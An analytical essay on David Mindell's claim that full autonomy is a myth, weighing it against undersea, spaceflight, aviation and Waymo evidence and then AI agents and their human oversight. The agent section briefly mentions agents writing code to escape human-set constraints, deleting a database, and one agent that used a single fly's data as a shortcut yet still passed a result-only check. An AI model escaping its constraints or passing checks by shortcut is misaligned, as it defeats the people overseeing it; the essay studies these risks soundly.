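# David Mindell's myth of full autonomy and its bearing on AI agents

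## What Mindell means by the myth of full autonomy

David Mindell is an engineer and historian of technology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015), he studied robots in the deep ocean, aviation, war and space, where people have relied on them for thirty or forty years, often because they could not go there themselves. He wanted to know what that experience can teach about the robots now arriving on ordinary roads. He concluded that people are involved somewhere in every one of these systems, and that the fully autonomous robot is a myth.

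Mindell came to the subject as a practitioner. In 1988, straight out of college, he joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole, an oceanographic institution in Massachusetts. By the time of the book, he had worked in undersea robotics for twenty-five years and joined more than thirty expeditions. He also flies aeroplanes, and his earlier book *Digital Apollo* is a history of the computers and software used to land astronauts on the Moon. He co-founded Humatics, which develops technology for human-centred automation, so his interest in his conclusion is commercial as well as scholarly.

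Automation means that a machine does all or part of a task that a person used to do. Autonomy is a machine's capacity to choose and carry out actions for some period without human direction. Mindell accepts that both exist, and grants that machines respond to their surroundings on their own for certain periods. He uses "full autonomy" to mean that a machine operates entirely on its own, with no human direction at any stage. This definition is much stricter if "any stage" covers the machine's whole life rather than only the hours when it is running.

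### The three myths

The book's subtitle, *Robotics and the Myths of Autonomy*, uses the plural "myths". Mindell read out his definitions in a lecture at Google in October 2015, the month the book came out.

The myth of linear progress is the idea that technology evolves from people on the spot, to people operating at a distance, to fully autonomous robots. Mindell's example is the political scientist Peter Singer, who wrote in *Wired for War* that policymakers and the technology itself were both "pushing humans out of the loop". As late as 2014, a writer in Air & Space Forces Magazine also described the Predator, the US Air Force's remotely piloted aircraft, as "just a waypoint on the road to fully autonomous systems". Mindell sees no evidence that this is a natural evolution, and thinks people are getting closer to their machines.

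The myth of replacement is the idea that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell draws on human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, which has found that automation rarely just mechanises a task. It tends to make the task more complex, and it often adds to the workload or moves it to somebody else. *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement* (Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues, 2018) similarly argues that when armed forces buy automation to save staff, the operators acquire the extra job of monitoring it.

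The myth of full autonomy is the "utopian idea" that robots can operate entirely on their own. Hathaway's review of *Our Robots, Ourselves* quotes the book this way, but a transcript of the lecture has "should" instead of "can". The difference may be the speaker's or transcriber's slip, but whether robots can work without people and whether they should are separate questions, and Mindell argues about both.

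Mindell thinks automation changes the kind of human involvement a task requires but does not eliminate it. He told the Google audience that a machine that operates entirely independently of human direction is "a useless machine". He expects to find a "wrapper of human control" around any apparently autonomous system: the people who design it, give it a task, launch it, watch it, recover it and use what it brings back. He therefore has little interest in sorting machines into manned and unmanned, and would rather ask who the people are, where they are, what they are doing and when.

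Little of this was new in 2015, and Mindell cites one of his forerunners. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, published *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*. Its task force wrote that no system is fully autonomous, and that no soldier or sailor is either. The task force thought the armed services used too little autonomy, and it wanted to reassure commanders who pictured computers taking uncontrolled action. A year later, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues took up the board's findings and divided autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have a lot of one and little of the other. They added that even a thermostat looks autonomous if the task is narrow enough, and that no machine or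 person performs competently in every situation.

### The perfect five

Mindell's alternative to full autonomy borrows a ten-level scale from Thomas Sheridan, an MIT mechanical engineer. Sheridan and Verplank introduced it in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level one, the person does the work. At slightly higher levels, the computer offers options. Around the middle, it picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. Higher still, it acts first and reports afterwards. At level ten, it decides everything, including whether to tell anyone what it did.

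Mindell calls the middle of this scale the "perfect five". By this he means a machine that a person can understand and trust, and can move up and down the levels by turning functions on and off as the situation requires, rather than one fixed at level five. He took the idea from Apollo. By Mindell's account, Neil Armstrong moved the computer to a less automated mode before landing, rather than switching it off as legend has it.

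Mindell also thinks partial autonomy is harder to build than full autonomy, so the most automated machine is not necessarily the most advanced. He told IEEE Spectrum in 2015 that engineers had worked out twenty years earlier how to make an aeroplane take off, get around weather and land by itself. They had barely begun to work out how to make it do so in crowded airspace, over people's heads and into a busy airport.

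The number is the weak part of the idea. The Defense Science Board task force that Mindell quotes with approval urged the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy altogether. It pointed out that a system can be at several levels at once, with one function delegated to the computer while another waits for a person. It also thought people had misread Sheridan's levels, which were meant to describe how a person and a machine share the work at a given moment, not stages for engineers to advance through. This criticism applies less to Mindell's movable five than it would to a fixed setting.

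The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) raised a different difficulty by putting automation and human control on separate axes, so that a designer can seek a high degree of both. If he is right, a designer doesn't need to find a midpoint between them. Mindell's account of Apollo arguably fits this picture better than it fits Sheridan's, since he says the computer's sophistication gave the astronauts more control. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study human performance in complex workplaces, go further and doubt that any scale of levels helps designers much. It seems best to read "perfect five" as a slogan for adjustable control rather than as an exact position on a scale.

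### Four claims under one word

Calling full autonomy a myth runs together at least four claims. Mindell does not separate them, but they need very different support.

- (a) Every machine carries its designers' intentions.
- (b) A machine wholly independent of human direction would be useless.
- (c) When systems leave the laboratory, and lives or resources are at stake, people rein in their autonomy.
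- (d) Designers should therefore aim for the perfect five.

Claim (a) is easily true, because somebody wrote the software, and Mindell sees any programming as putting human intentions and a human view of the world into code that will run later. The obvious objection is that this is trivial, since it also holds for a thermostat and would hold for a machine that ran for fifty years without any human input. Mindell himself counts landmines as autonomous weapons. A landmine carries its designer's intentions, but nobody is in control of it when somebody steps on it. His wrapper is also very wide. For a cargo helicopter he helped develop, it included the marines on the ground who needed the supplies. If wanting the delivery is enough to put a person in the wrapper, it is unsurprising that every useful machine has one.

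A decent reply to this is that (a) is useful because it leads people to find out who made which decision, and when, even though it was never much good for measuring how independent a machine is. Mindell's best example is a car from the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles that the Pentagon's research agency organised. The car had a 1,300-line configuration file, with 1,300 parameters that people had to set by hand. Although spectators would have seen nobody in the car, anyone who asked Mindell's four questions would have found 1,300 decisions that people had made before the start.

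Such decisions can settle what counts as dangerous. Mindell argues that when a designer fixes in advance what the machine will let a driver do, the judgement moves from the driver to "a group of people sitting around the table six months before". He grants that these people are probably not tired, have longer to deliberate, and outnumber the driver, but they cannot see what the driver sees. He concludes only that others should be able to find out who made the judgement and why, not that the driver should always have the final say.

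This makes (a) defensible as a method of inquiry, but not as evidence against machine independence, because the engineers who set the parameters were not driving the car. The method also works best when we can identify who made a decision. Mindell remarked at Google that engineers try to eliminate hand-set parameters, and that he was curious how many the newer cars had. Two years later, in Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017), he worried about systems that learn from data and then act in the world, and about human perspectives entering technology in ways his students could not see. People choose the data and training method that produce a learned value, but they don't set the value itself, so we can still trace the decision to people, but much less exactly than with a hand-set parameter.

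Whether claim (b) is true depends on what "independent of human direction" covers. If it covers the machine's whole life, (b) is nearly true by definition, because a machine that nobody gave a task and whose results reach nobody has no one to be useful to. If it covers only the time when the machine is running, (b) is false. Mindell himself describes undersea vehicles that leave the ship in the morning, run their survey lines and come back with maps. The defensible version of (b) is therefore the first, which puts no limit on how long a machine can operate before anyone checks on it. It also doesn't show that fully independent machines are impossible, since people can build useless or harmful ones.

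Mindell's argument depends mainly on (c), which is a generalisation about history. "I'm not arguing this from first principles," he said in MIT News' *Robots and us*, and he pointed to forty years of examples. He told IEEE Spectrum that the book contains thirty to forty of them and that in every one, human judgement and experience temper the autonomy. The Predator is a typical case. By his account, its originators imagined an aircraft that would fly without human assistance, but it ended up needing hundreds of people to operate.

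For (c) to hold beyond the cases in the book, those cases must be a fair sample, and their cause must be something that better computers will not remove. The cause Mindell proposes is that full autonomy requires engineers to understand the task and the environment completely before the trip begins, while people on the front line keep seeing things that no one foresaw. He therefore finds it hard to picture a driverless car without a red stop button, since leaving it out would mean that the person in the car could have nothing to add.

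Mindell allows for exceptions, which follow from the same reasoning. He expects fully autonomous vehicles in places such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, where conditions are well controlled and change little. His claim is therefore about open settings where something is at stake. A system in such a setting would count against it if people came to trust the system with more and more, until they removed their own controls.

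When a member of the Google audience asked whether the perfect five would still apply in twenty years, Mindell answered that his argument was empirical and that "I could be wrong in 20 years". He added that someone told in 1960 how powerful computers would become would have expected fully autonomous ships to follow. Computers did become that powerful, but people still intervened in all of these systems.

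Claim (d) is advice, and (c) supports it only if the people who limited the machines' autonomy were right to do so. If they stepped in because the machines failed without them, designers should plan for human control from the beginning. If they stepped in out of caution or distrust, the same history could support the opposite advice, and Mindell's own forerunners provide some evidence for that reading. The Defense Science Board task force found that proven capabilities, including automatic take-off and landing, were underused, and it blamed poor design, rushed deployment and operators' lack of trust. Bradshaw and colleagues describe early Mars rovers whose abilities NASA did not fully use because a failure would have cost so much. They classify this as under-reliance, which they treat as an error. Counting how often people took back control is therefore not enough to distinguish between the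 two explanations.

The middle of the scale also has to be workable. A system that moves between levels keeps passing control between machine and person, and each handoff can go wrong. Mindell concedes this and wants engineers to concentrate on improving the handoffs. Google instead dropped the steering wheel from its cars. On Hathaway's reading of the book, Mindell suspects it did so because it is so hard to design for drivers whose attention wanders and whose skills fade. Mindell calls the result "more brittle" than automation built around a person. But someone could accept all thirty or forty of his examples and still side with Google about cars, reasoning that a driver who has stopped paying attention is a poor safeguard.

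Mindell has one argument for (d) that doesn't depend on the historical record. He told IEEE Spectrum that there is no natural kind of progress and that it is up to people to choose the kind they want. He prefers collaboration between people and machines partly because he finds it more humane. Anyone who shares that preference can aim for the perfect five for its own sake even if (c) is false, though performance might suffer. But as a prediction about which machines will work best when lives are at stake, (d) is only as well supported as (c).

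## Evidence from undersea, aviation, space and driverless vehicles

Claim (c), that people limit a machine's autonomy once lives or resources are at stake, depends on Mindell's case histories. For each one, it helps to know what the engineers planned, what they built, where the people ended up, and whether those people stepped in out of need or distrust.

### Undersea vehicles

In 1981 Robert Ballard, who co-founded the laboratory where Mindell later worked, set out a plan in National Geographic for exploring the seafloor from a ship. A fibre-optic cable would connect the ship to a towed sled, and a small robot called Jason would leave the sled to look around. Mindell remembers that he and his colleagues were all convinced exploration was moving from human to remote to autonomous.

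Jason had hardly any autonomy. *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries* (Mindell, 2015) describes an on-board computer that could switch the lights and instruments on and off, run the thrusters and do little else. Even when Jason seemed to hold a constant depth by itself, the feedback loop ran through a computer on the ship. The control room held a pilot, an engineer, a navigator, someone to log the data, a chief scientist and ten or twenty onlookers, who talked constantly about what they were seeing. Alvin, the laboratory's crewed submarine, carried two people and a pilot, so remote control let far more people take part while moving them off the seafloor.

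This counts against the myth of linear progress, but it is weak evidence for (c). Nobody restricted Jason's autonomy, because it had barely any. There was also little reason to add more, since a cable carried live video to a room full of experts.

James Kinsey's vehicles are a better test. Kinsey, an engineer who joined the same laboratory about twenty years after Mindell, wanted untethered vehicles to find hydrothermal vents, where hot water escapes through the seafloor. He built probabilistic models of how plumes spread from the vents, so that a vehicle could follow faint traces in its sensor readings back to the source. He came to think this was too much autonomy. The tasks were poorly defined and the surroundings kept changing, so whatever he programmed in was an assumption that might not hold on the next dive. People on the ship could often see more than the vehicle could.

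He also found it hard to understand why the vehicle did what it did. If it suddenly headed off to the south-west, the crew had to ask, "Is that a malfunction, or is it a part of the decision tree?" The vehicles were also expensive, so people wanted to know where they were.

Only one of Kinsey's reasons, the vehicle's lack of context, concerns what the vehicle could do, and a better model of the ocean might remove it. The other two, opacity and expense, are reasons to watch even a vehicle that is making good decisions, and they would weaken if vehicles became cheap enough to lose. Later designs do support Mindell's view, though. Engineers could have left autonomous vehicles to operate alone, but they gave them acoustic links to the ship, and the newest line of Woods Hole vehicles can switch between remote and autonomous operation. Mindell told MIT News that submersibles work better with "even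 a little communication".

### Spacecraft

The engineers who designed the Apollo computer imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. The astronauts instead got a dense set of instruments and controls, partly because they had asked for a larger role.

Mindell took his idea of the perfect five from Neil Armstrong's 1969 Moon landing. Armstrong began the final descent in a highly automated mode, in which he could shift the computer's landing target around the surface. To avoid a crater, he changed to a mode in which he controlled the craft's attitude (its orientation) with his right hand and its rate of descent with a switch in his left. The computer stayed on throughout and turned his inputs into commands for the spacecraft. Mindell compares this to how pilots fly an Airbus today. Soviet spacecraft of the period were more automated than Apollo, even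 though their analogue computers were less advanced.

The space shuttle may not have needed a pilot to land it. It had an automatic landing system that no crew ever used. Mindell says the pilots disliked the idea, or never got the chance to test it. The commander instead flew by joystick, following cues from the automatic landing software. If those cues were good enough to follow, the software might have been able to land the shuttle itself, but nobody found out whether it could. The use of manual landings seems to reflect pilots' preference, or caution about an untested system, more than a failure of automation.

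The Mars rovers are stronger evidence for Mindell's argument because the signal delay gives engineers good reason to hand decisions to the rover. Mindell puts the delay at about twenty minutes, which rules out steering by joystick. The rovers have autonomous functions that their operators use at certain times, but in Mindell's account they do no geology on their own. Scientists on Earth study the terrain together, as much on large paper maps as on screens, and tell the rover what to do next.

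Still, this is partly because of what the rovers are for. The scientists want to explore Mars, and a rover that chose its own research questions would be doing the part of the work they care about most. Taxi passengers mostly want to reach their destination, so they have less reason to want a role in the driving.

### Airliners and the failed handoff

Airliners can land automatically, but Mindell reports that some airlines are moving away from automatic landing, which he calls brittle and stressful, and towards head-up displays. These project guidance onto the pilot's view of the runway, or of where the runway will appear when cloud hides it. The software does the calculation and the pilot flies the aircraft, using the same procedure in all weather. This shift is probably his clearest example of people choosing less automation than was available in a working system.

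The opposite arrangement, in which automation flies the aircraft until it no longer can, produced what Mindell calls "the classic hand off tragedy". In June 2009 Air France flight 447, an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the pitot tubes, the probes that measure airspeed, and the automation passed control to the pilots. They let the aircraft stall, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. Mindell blames the abrupt transfer, poor cockpit displays and the pilots' faded manual skills.

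The 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigator, supports that outline but not every detail. The autopilot disconnected and the flight controls dropped to a mode called alternate law, in which computers still interpreted the pilot's stick movements but no longer prevented a stall. The pilots therefore had to fly an aircraft that looked familiar but had lost a protection they were used to. Mindell incorrectly told his Google audience that the aircraft gave up fly-by-wire, the computer interpretation of the stick, and left the crew in a fully manual mode. The investigators did find that neither co-pilot had trained in manual handling at high altitude, which supports Mindell's point about skills.

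The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a job because they think the operator is unreliable, but leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. This usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens. Taking over also needs more skill than routine operation, because something has already gone wrong, and the automation has taken away the practice that would have maintained the skill. The most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to step in, so their operators are the least prepared to do it, and Bainbridge concluded that these systems may need the most spending on training.

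Flight 447 is therefore awkward evidence for human control, because Mindell's first remedy is more automation at the critical moment. He argues that the aircraft should have kept itself stable for a while without the airspeed readings, as he says drones can. He would use the extra time to bring the crew back into the task, but an engineer could equally conclude that the machine should never depend on a person suddenly taking over. Airlines can at least require their pilots to train in simulators, whereas car makers cannot require this of their customers.

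### Whether extreme cases predict ordinary ones

The obvious objection to learning from extreme environments is that they are a biased sample. A deep-sea expedition or a Mars mission is rare and costly, so an expert crew adds little to the total cost, and losing the machine would be a disaster. The work also changes from day to day. In contrast, people drive the same streets millions of times, and the person available to help may be untrained, tired or drunk. Taxi companies would also like to eliminate the expense of a driver. These differences all make it more attractive to remove the person from driving.

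I think the objection is strong against the submersibles and spacecraft, and weaker against airliners, which fly routine trips in large numbers. But airliners also spread the cost of two pilots over many passengers. Mindell's best reply is the point he made to IEEE Spectrum that even minute flaws in a system would cause thousands of deaths across all the cars in a country. This is a good reason to demand a very safe machine, but human drivers' flaws are also multiplied across all those cars.

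Few of Mindell's opponents made any such case when the book came out. The economist Robin Hanson, himself sceptical of rapid automation, looked through dozens of reviews of the book for *Missing Engagement*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Seventy-five days after publication, he had found no thoughtful response from anyone who expected automation to advance quickly. He considered whether they knew Mindell's arguments were solid, or thought the past was no guide to automation's future, but found it more plausible that intellectuals market their own views and ignore competing ones. We can infer very little from such silence about whether Mindell was right.

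One reader did answer, with a joke about a man who declares that complex systems can't be automated while he waits at a traffic light, and that humans must stay in the loop as his automatic transmission changes gear. The point is that people stop noticing automation once it works, so a history of robots can easily leave out the successes. Mindell had used the automatic gearbox at Google to make the opposite point, noting that most cars still let the driver select a low gear. Both are right about the gearbox, but drivers hardly ever use that control, so it involves far less human control than Armstrong's landing did.

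### Driverless cars

Cars are the best test because they are common, ordinary people use them, and their failures can kill people. In 2015, Mindell expected fully driverless cars only in niche settings such as campuses. He also imagined a car whose autonomy would vary as it moved, with the driver doing more in snow or far from a phone mast. When IEEE Spectrum asked him about safety, he replied, "Who has demonstrated a fully autonomous car that is safer?" He saw "no evidence" that removing human judgement would help.

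It was a fair question in 2015. The Google project Mindell was criticising became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026 it operated in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026.

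Driverless cars carry passengers in San Francisco, so Mindell's prediction that they would be limited to niches such as campuses has failed. Their ridership also counts against his view that people would not be comfortable ceding control of driving to "a big, opaque corporation".

His defenders could fairly say that Waymo's cars do not drive everywhere. They are at Level 4 on the car industry's scale, meaning they do all the driving without supervision, but only under specified conditions, such as certain places and weather. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Level 5, which would cover all conditions, does not yet exist. The crash figures largely leave out snow, which is Mindell's own example. Waymo acknowledges that they come from cities with no appreciable snowfall. It began opening its service to the public in Denver in September 2026, so a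 winter there should help show how well its cars handle snow.

There is now direct safety evidence on Mindell's question. In the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with police-reported crashes by human drivers on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious injuries. The largest reduction was at junctions, where they had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles, and they were not significantly worse in any of eleven types of crash. Waymo reports cumulative reductions to June 2026 of 82% in crashes causing injury and 95% in those causing serious injury or death.

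A company's researchers have an interest in that result, so independent work matters more. One such study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. Companies have had to report scrapes that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below that of human drivers. The gap was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was about 3% higher than that of human drivers, though there were few crashes to count.

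These comparisons have limits. The IIHS team had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, because no other company publishes comparable ones, and their results can't be extended to Waymo's competitors. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes they counted were empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so, as Teoh and colleagues point out, it measures how people actually drive rather than how well they could.

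That last limit matters most for Mindell, because his alternative to a driverless car was a person working with good automation, not an ordinary driver in an ordinary car. The nearest available comparison comes from a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises the results over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than people driving recent models with modern driver-assistance features.

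The IIHS warns that drivers who must supervise partial automation pay less attention and trust the technology too much. This is Bainbridge's irony again, but drivers face it without the simulator training that pilots get. Driver assistance is not Mindell's "perfect five", though, and a better-designed partnership between driver and car might do better.

The figures also bear on another of Mindell's arguments, that people constantly make small corrections that prevent accidents in ways that are hard to see. If software couldn't match these corrections, the crash rate should have risen when the driver was removed, but it has fallen on the streets where Waymo operates.

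### The people behind the driverless car

Mindell's question about where the people are can still be answered at Waymo, which employs remote assistance agents to advise a car when it meets something confusing. In *Advice, Not Control: The Role of Remote Assistance* (2026), the company said that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles driving more than four million miles a week. That is one agent for about every 43 vehicles, and roughly 340 miles of driving for each hour an agent works.

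The company's safety chief told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of these agents are in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Senator Ed Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff, then issued a statement through his office calling on them to be honest about their technology's "reliance on human help". He wanted federal regulators to investigate.

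Waymo's reliance on its remote agents depends on what they do. The company told Markey that they have never driven a car remotely, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward at two miles an hour to clear a lane, but had done so only in training. The cars can also reject an agent's suggestions, according to Interaksyon's article of the same title. This reverses the arrangement on Apollo, where the person decided how much the computer would do. Staffing levels alone don't show how much Waymo depends on its agents, because rare advice could still be essential. The frequency of interventions, which Markey also asked the companies about, would be a better measure.

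The agents are part of the wrapper of human control, and claims (a) and (b) still stand, as they would whatever the crash record. Mindell returned to (a) in a later podcast, Becoming Radical's *When Machines and People Team Up*, in which Waymo came up as an example. "Every robot is made by people, right?" he said. He also said he was prepared for a moment when robots cross "some usability threshold" and seem to appear everywhere. That view leaves more room for a break with the past than his book did.

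Claim (c) is harder to defend. Waymo's cars carry passengers through open cities with lives at stake, and the company removed the driver as the technology matured. People still limit where such machines operate and stay available to help, but this supports only a weaker version of the claim. It is much less human involvement than Mindell found with the Predator drone, which relied on hundreds of people. The stronger version holds up better undersea and on Mars, where the task keeps changing and people want to do part of it themselves.

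Most of the safety case for claim (d), the advice to aim for the perfect five, no longer holds for city taxis. The advice remains more plausible for aircraft, whose pilots train for the handoff. The crash figures are not relevant to Mindell's separate argument that collaboration is more humane.

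## Whether the argument holds for AI agents

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that turns a goal into steps and carries them out with software tools. If a user asks one, in ordinary language, to analyse a folder of experimental data, the model interprets the request and draws up a plan. Software around the model then carries out the plan by opening files, running code, searching the web or logging into accounts. The model reads the result of each step and may change the plan before the next one. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh use the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did. Errors can enter when the model turns the goal into a plan and when the software carries out the plan.

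Mindell wrote about robots, and his comments on AI since 2015 have been brief, so applying his thesis to AI agents relies mostly on inference. He appeared on *Deployed*, an undated podcast from the robotics company Cobot. According to the company's summary, he discussed why industrial change runs on "human time" and takes about thirty years, and why every technology story, including OpenAI's, is a human story. Another podcast called its episode with him *Why Robots Can’t (And Shouldn’t!) Be Fully Autonomous*. The title combines the same two claims as his Google lecture, though the host may have chosen the wording.

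AI agents differ from the robots Mindell describes in ways that affect his argument. Someone who gives an agent a task also hands over the judgement about how to do it, which Passi and Singh call delegating discretion as well as action. Kinsey's undersea vehicles had some discretion too, since they worked out their own route to a hydrothermal vent, and their crews had similar trouble telling a decision from a malfunction. But Kinsey could respond by programming the vehicles to have less discretion, whereas discretion is most of what a user wants from an agent.

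An agent is also software, so a company can run a thousand copies for the cost of the computing. Jason had a control room full of experts, whereas one person may have to oversee many agents that work faster than anyone can check. Passi and Singh describe an experiment in which researchers asked five agents which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that a person checking the answer would need roughly half an hour to read.

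### The AI-planned drives on Mars

In December 2025 an AI model took over route planning that people normally do for a robot of the kind Mindell studied. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) reported in *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later, on routes that Anthropic's model Claude had planned. Human planners normally study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts following new instructions. For these drives, Claude examined orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced the waypoints.

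JPL's announcement says the team used Claude to plan a Mars rover's route "without the input of human route planners". Mindell would ask who the people were, where they were, what they were doing and when, and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* gives most of the answers. The people were JPL's engineers and rover drivers, working on Earth. Before Claude began, they gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. After it finished, they ran its commands through a simulation that modelled more than 500,000 variables, then reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. Ground-level photographs, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route more precisely there. Nobody could steer during the drive because of the signal delay, although the rover's AutoNav system could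 avoid obstacles between waypoints.

The two accounts are compatible if JPL meant only the first draft of the route. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making Claude look capable, so its admission that the drivers corrected the plan seems believable to me.

The drives fit Mindell's picture well, but they are an easy case for it. A rover on Mars is almost irreplaceable, and the engineers could check each plan in full before sending it. The drives also gave a machine a judgement that people had made for 28 years, and turned the planners into reviewers. Anthropic reports that the engineers expect Claude to halve the time they spend planning routes, and it also counts less time spent on training as a benefit. The people who adjusted the route near the ripples knew how to plan a drive themselves, but Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" suggests that drivers who mostly approve Claude's routes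 may become worse at noticing when a route needs adjusting.

### What full autonomy means for an agent

Researchers and companies do not agree on what an agent is, let alone a fully autonomous one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that OpenAI stresses accomplishing tasks independently in its definition, while Anthropic stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. They also describe a study in which users were unsure of their role. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to type a request because they didn't know how far the agent would go. This is Mindell's handoff problem with the added difficulty that users may not know when a handoff is due.

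*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) bases its scale on what the user does rather than on what the machine can do.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions, with help from the agent on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may be unable to take control directly |
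| 4 | Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off |

They mainly claim that designers choose an agent's level of autonomy, and that this choice is separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent may still have to ask before every action. Mindell similarly denies that technology evolves towards full autonomy by itself. They also want an outside body to certify the highest level at which an agent may run, given its tools and surroundings. People could still move the agent up and down below that ceiling, as the perfect five requires.

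Feng and colleagues' proposed test of an agent's level of autonomy is less convincing. An evaluator would first run the agent alone, then add human help until it succeeded, and infer the level from the help it needed. But an agent might need help either because its makers designed it to consult people or because it wasn't good enough to finish the task alone. The test wouldn't distinguish between these reasons, even though Feng and colleagues set out to separate design from capability.

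Even at level 5, somebody makes the original request and can reach an off-switch, so this is not full autonomy in Mindell's sense. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) defines full autonomy differently again, as an agent's ability to write and run its own code beyond the constraints people set for it. The four researchers, at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, considered how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including safety, privacy and accuracy. They concluded that risks to people grow as people give up control, and they found no clear benefit in giving it up entirely. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

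This argument is reasoned from product descriptions and earlier research, and does not measure how often agents cause harm at each level of autonomy. Feng and colleagues suggest two situations where it might fail. A user's corrections could make the result worse if the material is too complex for the user to follow, and an agent's mistakes in a sealed simulation might not reach the outside world.

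Mindell and Mitchell's group mean different things by full autonomy. His claim that it is a myth therefore doesn't contradict their warning against building it, although the warning presupposes that it could be built. An agent that writes code to get past its constraints would be fully autonomous by the group's definition but not by Mindell's, because it still has makers and a user who asked it for something.

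Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency* (2025), criticise Mitchell's group for assuming that full autonomy is attainable. They regard agency as a status that people grant to others, tied to being accountable for one's actions, rather than a quantity inside a machine. They compared definitions of agents in AI research from the 1990s and found that most left out accountability. They argue that talk of "increasing agency" therefore suits companies that may want to avoid blame for what their products do.

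Their advice is in the spirit of claim (a), that people should look for whoever made the decisions. The point about blame is weaker, since they identify an incentive but don't show that companies act on it. They also cite an experiment suggesting that when a robot does harm, people tend to look for another human to hold accountable, which would make the excuse less convincing. Deciding who must answer for an agent doesn't tell us how much it can do before anyone checks, and it won't bring back a database the agent has deleted.

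### What people do around agents

Mindell's question about what the people are doing is harder to answer for agents than for the Mars drives, because people can be responsible for an agent without understanding what it did. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on ordinary scientific tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group. The agent's answer fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed if the team had checked only the result. When the team retraced the agent's steps, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average.

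The lead researcher described another error that is even easier to miss. The programming language Python starts counting at zero and MATLAB starts at one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for the difference can shift every label by one frame of video. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible.

Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know what the system can and cannot do, see what it is doing, control how it behaves, and have the chance to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders mostly provided ways to intervene, and sometimes control, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. Mindell's red stop button has the same weakness, since it is of little use to somebody who cannot tell when to press it.

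Users can try to prevent errors by specifying the method in advance, but this has drawbacks. The laboratory compared sparse instructions with detailed ones in a small experiment, and the agent did slightly worse with the sparse version. The detailed version cost more to run because the agent had to process more text. The team also worried that detailed instructions could give away the solution, leaving the agent to assemble an answer the scientists had already worked out.

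The fieldwork shows how errors get past people but doesn't measure how often. It may also overstate how well people oversee agents, because these researchers were building tests and had strong reasons to retrace the agent's steps. Someone who uses an agent to save time has much less reason to do so.

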